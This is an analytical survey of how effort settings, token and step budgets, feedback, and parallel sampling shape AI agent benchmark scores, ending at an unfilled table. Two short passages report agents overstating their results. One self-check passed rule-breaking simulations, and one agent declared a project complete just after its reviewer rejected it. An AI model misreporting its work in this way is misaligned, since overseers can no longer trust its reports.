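*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant comparison for automated AI research. In the study, two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, used data from an online word game to build statistical models of the players. In some runs these models had to predict each player's next action, and in others they had to simulate whole sessions. Each agent was tested at three effort levels. Covering every combination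 of task, quality measure, effort level and data split took 144 runs.

Effort strongly affected how much the agents did. From the lowest to the highest setting, the median number of newly processed tokens (those not read from a cache) rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. Both agents also wrote longer programs, of about 260 lines at the highest setting. But effort had only a weak effect on quality. Each run targeted one of four quality measures, and the overall effect of effort was not significant for any of them at the corrected threshold of 0.0125. The lowest p-value was 0.029.

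He and colleagues conclude that effort is "more like a resource-control parameter than a reliable path to better models". They also report that more effort lowered "utility" in all eight combinations of agent, task and quality measure. Their definition of utility almost guarantees this result, because it subtracts cost and time from performance and so falls whenever a run costs more and does no better. Utility therefore measures whether extra effort is worth its cost, not whether it improves capability. On quality alone, the estimated trend was slightly positive for all four measures. The experiment had at most 36 runs per measure and no repeated runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

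More effort didn't reduce the agents' overconfidence either. They assessed themselves accurately on prediction but often overrated their simulations. In one run at maximum effort, the agent's own check passed, but the researchers' evaluation rejected almost all of its simulated sessions for breaking the game's rules.

### Effort under a step limit

The clearest drop in scores at higher effort comes from *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 tasks in which an agent receives conflicting information from other agents. For example, another agent might report that a software update succeeded when a dashboard shows that it failed. The agent has to find out the truth and then fix the problem, normally within 20 steps. It passes only if it satisfies every required check. The table gives pass rates, with standard errors, for six of the ten models tested at all three effort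 levels.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% ± 1.7 | 25.3% ± 1.8 | 25.2% ± 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% ± 1.4 | 17.0% ± 1.5 | 20.8% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% ± 1.7 | 23.0% ± 1.7 | 24.5% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 1.6 | 19.8% ± 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% ± 1.1 | 9.8% ± 1.2 | 12.0% ± 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% ± 1.4 | 3.2% ± 0.7 | 3.0% ± 0.7 |

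Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by 10.5 points from low to high effort. That is nearly seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 7 points, about three standard errors, also looks real. The other eight models' scores all changed by less than 4 points.

At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 5. Lai and colleagues attribute this in one place to reasoning loops that crowd out useful actions, and in another to repeated tool calls. Repeated tool calls better explain running out of steps, because long reasoning within a call uses tokens but not steps. Perhaps the model's reasoning kept leading it to the same action. The score describes Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort with a 20-step limit, and could be quite different with more steps.

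Another Gemini model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 12.8% of tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 29.2% with a limit of 40. The second score is slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's 28.7%, the top score in the main results. Astra's runs averaged 26.1 steps, so its limit must have been higher than 20. A reader who compared Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 20 steps would mistake a difference in limits for a large difference between the models.

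Limits on time and money can have the same effect. In the Terminal-Bench runs by Sun and colleagues, each model had the same time limit for a task at every effort level, so slower xhigh runs were more likely to time out. Some of Sol's eight losses could have been timeouts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passed the tests but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, which puts expensive settings at a disadvantage. Testers who find a lower score at higher effort should report how many runs reached a limit and, if many did, repeat those runs with a higher limit.

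### When two models change places

More effort seems to help most when a model at a lower setting stops too early or overlooks a requirement, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the web application builders apparently did. It helps less when the model already does enough work at a low setting, and it can hurt when the model uses its extra turns to repeat itself under a tight limit. Two models are most likely to swap ranks when they differ in these respects, because the lower-scoring model must gain more than the other by more than the original gap.

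On Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 25.5 points at low reasoning effort and by 4.3 at high. GPT-5.4's lowest score was still above Gemini's highest, so mismatched settings could not have reversed their order. They could have changed how Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked against other models. At high, it beat Gemini 3 Flash (48.4%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (42.2%), but it would have scored below both if Ye and colleagues had run it at medium and left the other two at their highest settings.

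CLASHarness reports a reversal that chance can't easily explain. Gemini 3.5 Flash led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.2 points at low effort, or about three standard errors, and trailed by 9.0 points at high effort, or about six. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also swapped places, but the evidence for that reversal is weaker. Luna's 5.7-point lead at low effort is probably real, while Sonnet's 1.0-point lead at high effort is well within the error, so it is only safe to conclude that Sonnet caught up.

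A leak can also reverse the ranking of two models as effort increases. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, GPT-5.6 Luna trailed the more expensive Terra by 39% to 57% at low effort but led it by 84% to 73% at xhigh. In the corrected environment, Terra was slightly ahead at both settings. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 44 tasks, but a reader relying on the original scores would have concluded that Luna was the better programmer at xhigh effort.

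## Where scores stop rising as the token budget grows

Doubling the step limit on CLASHarness more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. After a jump like that, a tester will want to double the limit again, and to keep doubling it unless the score levels off.

In AISI's experiments, scores on medical questions barely changed beyond the usual budget, while scores on hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. But scores can level off before a model reaches its limit, because the harness ends the runs or the agent quits with most of its budget unused.

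### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. The benchmarks were TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) and HealthBench (medical advice). The researchers added existing AISI data on two cyber tests, The Last Ones and a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The cyber data cover a partly different set of models, bringing the total to 12 models.

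On the five main benchmarks, effort stayed at high for the OpenAI models and xhigh for the Anthropic ones, and every call had a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. The study therefore measures only the effect of the run budget, and its curves might look different at another effort setting. The cap on the run budget ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, counting input, output and reasoning. Once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary so that an agent could keep working without filling its context window. An agent could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

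This table compares each benchmark's score at the usual published budget with its score at the study's cap, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is the gain divided by log₁₀(cap / usual budget).

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
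| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in token budget, TerminalBench scores gained nearly as much as FrontierMath scores. TerminalBench's total gain was small, but its budget rose by only 37%. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores were flat both in total and per tenfold increase. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

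The "usual budgets" are partly estimates. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time instead, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, and the researchers used their own runs to convert those limits into tokens. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most TerminalBench tasks is probably much closer to the bottom of the estimated range, about 0.9 million tokens.

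### The 25% gain on software tasks

In a later summary, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems at first to conflict with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks.

Most of the difference comes from the starting point. AISI starts at 1 million tokens, while the table starts at the top of the usual range, after most of the improvement has happened.

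AISI's figures probably also use a different unit, relative increases rather than percentage points. AISI gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, starting from 1 million tokens. A gain of 22 percentage points would exceed the 11.9-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam from a far lower starting budget, which is impossible if both figures come from the same rising curve. A relative increase fits much better, since FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%. On the two software benchmarks, the models averaged about 66% at the caps, so a relative gain of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

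Both results can therefore be right. For TerminalBench, AISI's figure is probably the better guide to what a typical test misses, because most of the benchmark's tasks have short time limits.

### What counts as a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising at the cap by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having leveled off if g is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a g below 1 means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

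That is a strict test, and for some benchmarks the result depends on one or two runs. The 71 cyber tasks were attempted five times each, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the score. The curve counts as flat with one success in the second half of the budget and as still rising with two. On FrontierMath, one late success in 60 attempts is enough for the curve to count as still rising.

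The clearest results don't depend on such margins. By this rule, all six models leveled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones and one other attack, and reported no plateau. In newer data on The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the cap, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had leveled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 leveled off because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview because it already completed most of the attack's 32 steps.

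Other definitions can lead to a different conclusion about the same curve. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for the smallest budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there. It found no such budget for AIME, because accuracy never settled. For a model that scores 76% with 10 million tokens and 80% without a cap, 10 million would be enough by this definition. But if the model needed 100 million tokens to reach 80%, it would still be gaining 4 points per tenfold increase, well above the limit of 1. The 95% rule is reasonable for choosing an economical budget but poor for ruling out a dangerous ability, because the successes it ignores are likely to be on the hardest tasks.

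A tester can also stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success, which AISI recommends looking for. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the evaluation company Irregular, the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs hardly ever succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Stopping at the lowest point works well for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but it could miss tasks that need a larger budget. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

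Differences between the tasks help reconcile Ruiloba Portilla's finding that scores leveled off in every release period with AISI's apparently conflicting results. He relied mostly on exam questions, which give a model little to check its work against, while an agent attacking a network finds out at each step whether something worked.

### Feedback and the best submission

McFadyen and colleagues ran each of the five main benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the harness responded to every submission with the same confirmation that the answer was saved. In the other, it showed the agent whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

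Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it between the usual budget and the cap. Feedback also significantly improved success on SWE-Bench Pro, though by less. The researchers found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

In both conditions, a run on a pass-or-fail benchmark counts as solved once any submission is correct, even if the agent later replaces it. An agent that answers 41, then 42, then 43 gets full credit if the right answer is 42, without having to identify which of the three is right. This scoring is close to pass@k within a single run, and like pass@k it assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer.

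To check how much this matters, the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where the drop was largest because agents often gave a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

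The right scoring rule depends on what the user can check. An attacker finds out immediately whether an exploit works, so it is realistic to give an agent correctness feedback on hacking tasks. Someone who asks a hard scientific question usually gets no such feedback and will probably act on the agent's last answer. AI research involves both situations, since researchers can test code quickly but not research directions.

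Best-submission scoring also means the curves can never fall, because McFadyen and colleagues derived them from long runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. *OpenRUA* (2026), a robotics study, draws its curves in a similar way and cautions that they don't come from separate runs under each budget.

Scores rise less consistently when each budget is tested in separate runs. In *TML-Bench* (2026), agents had 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for each of four data science competitions. In 17 of the 40 pairings of model and competition, the score fell at least once as the time increased. With five runs per point, much of this is probably noise, so a short curve from a few separate runs can establish little.

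### Runs that end before the budget does

McFadyen and colleagues ended runs for repetition as well as for reaching the token cap. If an agent submitted three or more answers in a row without doing any other work, a judge model compared them, and the run ended if they all meant the same thing. On HealthBench without feedback, this rule ended every run before it had used its 10 million tokens. The flat curve therefore shows that agents in this harness quickly ran out of new answers. These runs didn't test what 10 million tokens of productive work on a medical question would achieve. On TerminalBench without feedback, over a third of the runs used the whole budget, which is consistent with scores that were still rising.

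Agents also stop without any such rule. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their remaining tokens, computing budget and time at any point. Both stopped after spending less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Doubling that agent's budget would probably have made no difference, but prompting it to continue might have. The testers behind PostTrainBench, another benchmark of AI research, prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

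Telling an agent how much of its token budget remains can help it stop at the right time. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents built simulation models under a cap on output tokens. When the harness reported the remaining budget, 2 of 16 runs hit the cap, compared with 10 of 24 without the notice. Four of the runs without the notice, but none with it, had already saved a passing model when they hit the cap.

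The level at which a score flattens also depends on how the agent uses its tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, comparing different ways of using the same token budgets. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 73% of the tasks by reasoning alone, 78% when it made several attempts and the best one counted, and 93% when a single agent revised its code after feedback. By 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback had reached about 98% or more, while the other two had flattened well below 100%. A tester who tried only reasoning would have found a real plateau, but its level would have depended on the method as much as on the model. Reports of a plateau are therefore much easier to interpret if they state how the runs ended and what feedback the agents received.

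### Why a cap cuts off long tasks first

In AISI's comparison of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed for a task rise with human time roughly as a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

In The Last Ones, for example, 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work comes to 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for tasks of up to an hour and 40 minutes, and a cap of 50 million for tasks of up to 33 hours. The same caps are enough only for shorter tasks if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, because the budget must then cover its slower successful runs as well as its quickest.

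The number of tokens needed per hour of human work varies a great deal, however. According to a May 2026 AISI post, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of these tasks takes a person 12 hours, so the models needed at most about 200,000 tokens per human hour on it.

AISI's rule of thumb that a one-hour task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions also implies faster growth than its own power law. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, the power law predicts between 26 million and 80 million for a 40-hour working week. Some week-long tasks might fit within a cap of 50 million tokens, but others clearly wouldn't. AISI mentions that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks in MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark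 in which agents rebuild existing programs. Testers can use the relationship to identify a budget that is probably too small, but it isn't precise enough to set one.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It found that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used on 500 SWE-bench tasks. However, it counted all tokens, including those from failed runs, whereas AISI counted only those in the successful run that used the fewest. The SWE-bench tasks probably also vary less in length than AISI's, which would hide much of the relationship between difficulty and token use.

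Agents that use tokens inefficiently reach a cap sooner. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48, while GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75. Most of the agents with public weights already used many tokens on the small circuits, so they had little room to use more on the large ones.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the tokens needed for a success grow no faster than the hours a human would need, so the agent's cost as a share of the human's wages need not rise as tasks get longer. This is the sustainable pattern in Redwood Research's distinction.

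### Time horizons at two budgets

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimates that current frontier agents complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on a budget of 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours with a larger budget.

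A budget 20 times as large made the frontier horizon 7 times as long. If tokens had been the only limit, the power law would predict at least a 20-fold increase. The agents probably also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as early mistakes they never recover from.

The test may also understate the increase. Its longest task is 12 hours, so the estimated horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI had earlier needed the lower cap to calculate horizons at all. It obtained the newer figure from a penalized fit, which keeps an estimate from growing without limit when an agent passes nearly every task. The 2-hour figure also needs care, because the near-perfect results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at that budget suggest longer horizons for those two models. It presumably comes from a trend line through several models.

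The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by 7, the trend line would have moved up without getting steeper. It got steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. For a sense of scale, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper. (AISI's 4.7 months covers a longer period, so this isn't an estimate of the actual doubling time.)

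McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see where newer models' gains come from. On most of their benchmarks, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and they succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. Token savings were less widespread, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models didn't use significantly fewer tokens per solved task. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

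### Forecasting from cheaper runs

A single run capped at 50 million tokens is inexpensive. AISI's runs with that cap cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. But testers also want to know how agents score with budgets far beyond 50 million tokens, and they would like to forecast those scores from cheaper runs.

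The simplest forecast is a straight line. In AISI's cyber data, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Suppose a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million. The slope formula gives

g = (63 − 60) / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 10 points per tenfold increase

and if the line holds, the model will score 73% with 100 million tokens.

Part of the uncertainty comes from chance. If the scores come from 500 attempts, the 3-point gain between 5 million and 10 million tokens represents 15 successes. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 4, which changes the slope by about 2.6 points. The forecast would then range from about 68% to 78%. The range should be wider than this because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

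A straight line must also fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. A logistic curve avoids this because it flattens as it approaches 100%. Fitted to the same two scores, it gives 72% at 100 million tokens, almost the same as the line, so the choice of curve matters little for one tenfold increase in the budget. It matters a good deal after three tenfold increases, at 10 billion tokens, where the line gives 93% and the logistic curve 86%.

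A more serious problem is that the slope depends on the tasks in the benchmark. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues analyze the straight line task by task in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, which appears to be one of the two technical papers AISI had promised. For a single task, the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. An agent's chance of solving the task is therefore close to zero at small budgets, rises over a fairly narrow range, and then levels off. The average over many tasks can form a straight line if the numbers of tokens they need are spread widely and evenly over the logarithmic scale.

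In the invented example, about 10% of the tasks become solvable with each tenfold increase in the token budget. But if no task in the benchmark needs between 10 million and 100 million tokens, the score will stay at 63%, however capable the model is. If many do, the score could rise well above 73%. Runs that stop at 10 million tokens can't show which is true, but the time a human would need for the unsolved tasks gives a rough hint.

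The forecast can be too high or too low. If the software benchmarks gained about 13 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, the same slope on a logarithmic scale would have predicted a gain of 3.6 points for SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million, but it gained only 0.3. In the power electronics study, one agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs with 115,000 output tokens and in 32 of 62 with 230,000. At the smaller budget, it had often used up its tokens before writing anything. A forecast based only on the near-zero scores at budgets up to 115,000 would not have predicted this increase.

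*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 71 research and engineering tasks in ten categories. Its method fits a logistic curve to the first part of each model's runs and also uses the model's scores on 29 other benchmarks. The method predicted average scores later in the runs with a typical error of 2.31 points, a small improvement on the 3.10-point error from assuming that scores would stop rising. The logistic curve fit better than a straight line in eight of the ten categories.

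These forecasts extended the observed budget by a factor of at most about 1.7. Zheng and colleagues used the first 60% of the budget to predict the rest, or the first 8 hours to predict the next 4. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million would be a tenfold extension. They also found that, on average, 83% of the models improved on a given task in the first interval but only 48% did in the last, even though average scores kept rising. A forecast for a group of models can therefore be accurate while the forecast for any one of them is wrong. In formal mathematics, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores that later diverged.

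Short runs seem more useful for ranking models than for showing which new tasks they can solve. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. If that means 20 runs in total, they used at most 20 million tokens per model. The full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, allows up to 26.75 billion. But they also report that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from older models and limited data. Safety assessments are usually concerned with those tasks, so a tester who saves money with short runs should probably spend some of it on full-length runs of the hardest tasks that no model has yet solved.

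## Parallel attempts and unreleased high-compute modes

A tester with 50 million tokens for a task can use them in one long run or split them into ten runs of 5 million, and may count the task as solved if any of the ten succeeds. Developers have published scores from parallel attempts, sometimes using configurations that no customer could buy, and readers tend to remember the model and its score but not the configuration.

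Whether such a score can be attributed to the model depends partly on how the attempts were reduced to one answer and on what else changed along with the compute. In the best-known cases, the harness or even the model changed.

### Turning several attempts into one answer

If an agent solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A user who can't recognize the right answer and picks one of the eight attempts at random succeeds only 20% of the time.

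A majority vote needs no grader, because it takes the most common answer. Its accuracy depends on whether the wrong answers match. If every failed attempt gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins outright only when at least five of the eight attempts find it, which happens about 1% of the time. If all the wrong answers differ, two right answers are enough, and the chance of getting at least two is about 50%. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, but two agents may fix the same bug with different code. McFadyen and colleagues chose pass@k over voting partly because several of their benchmarks have no natural way to count votes.

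In best-of-n, a selector scores n attempts and submits the one it rates highest. The selector can be a set of tests, another model or both. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, split the success rate of an agent that chooses among its own candidate answers into two factors:

P(success) = P(a right answer exists) × P(the agent submits it, given that it exists)

They call the factors coverage and selection. If coverage is 83% and the selector picks a right answer 70% of the time when there is one, the user gets a right answer about 58% of the time. A developer could report 83% as pass@8 or 58% as best-of-8 from the same eight attempts.

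Models are not always good at judging their own work. When Dahal and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how confident it was in its answers to contest-level proof problems, it rated a correct proof above an incorrect one about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When a separate controller running on the same model reviewed the proofs, the figure was 88%. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Still, a developer with a good way to select the best attempt can get much more from the same attempts than a customer without one.

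### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one run with splitting it equally among ten runs. With ten runs, they counted the task as solved if any run solved it.

They estimated pass@k from up to ten recorded runs per task. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 comes to 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

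The table gives the average over six models at each benchmark's full budget. The last column shows roughly how large the total budget had to be before ten runs did better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
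| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

Parallel runs helped a lot on the two benchmarks without tools and only a little on the three where an agent works in a persistent environment. The gain on FrontierMath was two extra successes among 72 problem-model pairs. On the agent benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only when it was near the cap, presumably because an agent given a tenth of a smaller budget ran out of tokens before making much progress.

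The 28-point gain on HealthBench probably overestimates the benefit of parallel attempts. The comparison matches token budgets but not actual token use, and single runs on HealthBench nearly always ended early because the agent kept repeating its answer. If each run stops after 100,000 tokens, ten runs use a million tokens, ten times as many as a single run, although both options fit within a budget of 10 million.

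HealthBench also has a noisy grader. Its scores differed from those of stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were too high about as often as too low. Pass@10 keeps the best of ten scores, so it favors answers that the grader scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, but this is true only of averages. An answer that deserves 0.30 would reach the study's passing mark of 0.38 about 37% of the time, and ten such answers with independent errors would almost certainly include a pass. The real effect is smaller because the errors cluster by question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a check, so grading errors can't explain much of the 19-point gain there.

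Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester who always splits the budget across parallel runs would therefore underestimate some of the newest models.

### Several agents on one budget

Agents can also divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with several kinds of team, all given the same total budget of thinking tokens. The questions required a chain of facts, and the agents had no tools. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps and passed the results along. In the debate team, two agents answered and criticized each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently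 and a judge picked one answer, which is best-of-n. The accuracies are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the systems could do any useful reasoning. The single agent won at 1,000 tokens, but by 10,000 the debate team and the ensemble had nearly caught up. The ensemble therefore needed a large enough total budget before splitting it stopped hurting performance, much like McFadyen and colleagues' parallel runs. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions with 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

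Tran and Kiela support the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. An agent's message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it was written from, so an ideal reader of the full material would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, though, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of extracting an answer from the material, which is nearly all of the difficulty in a hard mathematics problem.

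Here too, the systems used different amounts of the same allowance. Allowed 1,000 tokens on the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many alone as in the sequential team, yet scored higher (33% versus 29%). Each system solved questions that the other missed, and a perfect choice between their answers would have scored 39%. A developer with enough money and a reliable way to choose between answers can therefore benefit from adding a team, even if it scores lower than a single agent at an equal budget.

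### Anthropic's scores with parallel compute

When Anthropic launched Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in May and September 2025, it published SWE-bench Verified results both with and without what it called parallel test-time compute.

| Model | Single attempt | With parallel compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

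For the higher scores, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke tests already visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model choose one of the rest to submit. The scoring model chose without access to the hidden tests that decide the grade, as a real user would have to, so these scores are not pass@k.

Sonnet 4 with parallel compute scored 3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 without it. A reader who compared those two numbers would conclude that the newer model was worse, although Sonnet 4.5 scored higher when both models used parallel compute and when neither did. Anthropic avoided this by showing both scores side by side, but a leaderboard that copied only each model's best score would not show which scores used parallel compute.

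### The o3 preview

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, about four months before it released a model under that name. ARC Prize tested the preview on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in two configurations. The same model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. The 11.8-point difference is therefore a fairly clean measure of the gain from extra sampling, a little over 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

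The released model did much worse, scoring 41% at low effort and 53% at medium when ARC Prize tested it in April 2025. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model, that every compute level on sale was smaller than the version ARC Prize had tested in December, and that it hadn't trained the released model on ARC-AGI data. It had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The 23-point drop from 75.7% to 53% therefore reflects less compute, a different model and different training, and outsiders can't separate their effects. Sampling the April model 1,024 times would not have repeated the December test.

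OpenAI also claimed in December that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which runs that benchmark, got about 10% from the released model. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more test-time compute. The two tests also used different versions of the problem set, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch AI's. If that figure came from the preview at more ordinary settings, compute may explain most of the gap on FrontierMath. Compute seems less likely to explain most of the gap on the ARC puzzles, since even the preview's lower-compute configuration scored far higher than the released model did at medium effort.

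### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize measured that score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The best score in ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the total cost at each effort level.

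| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
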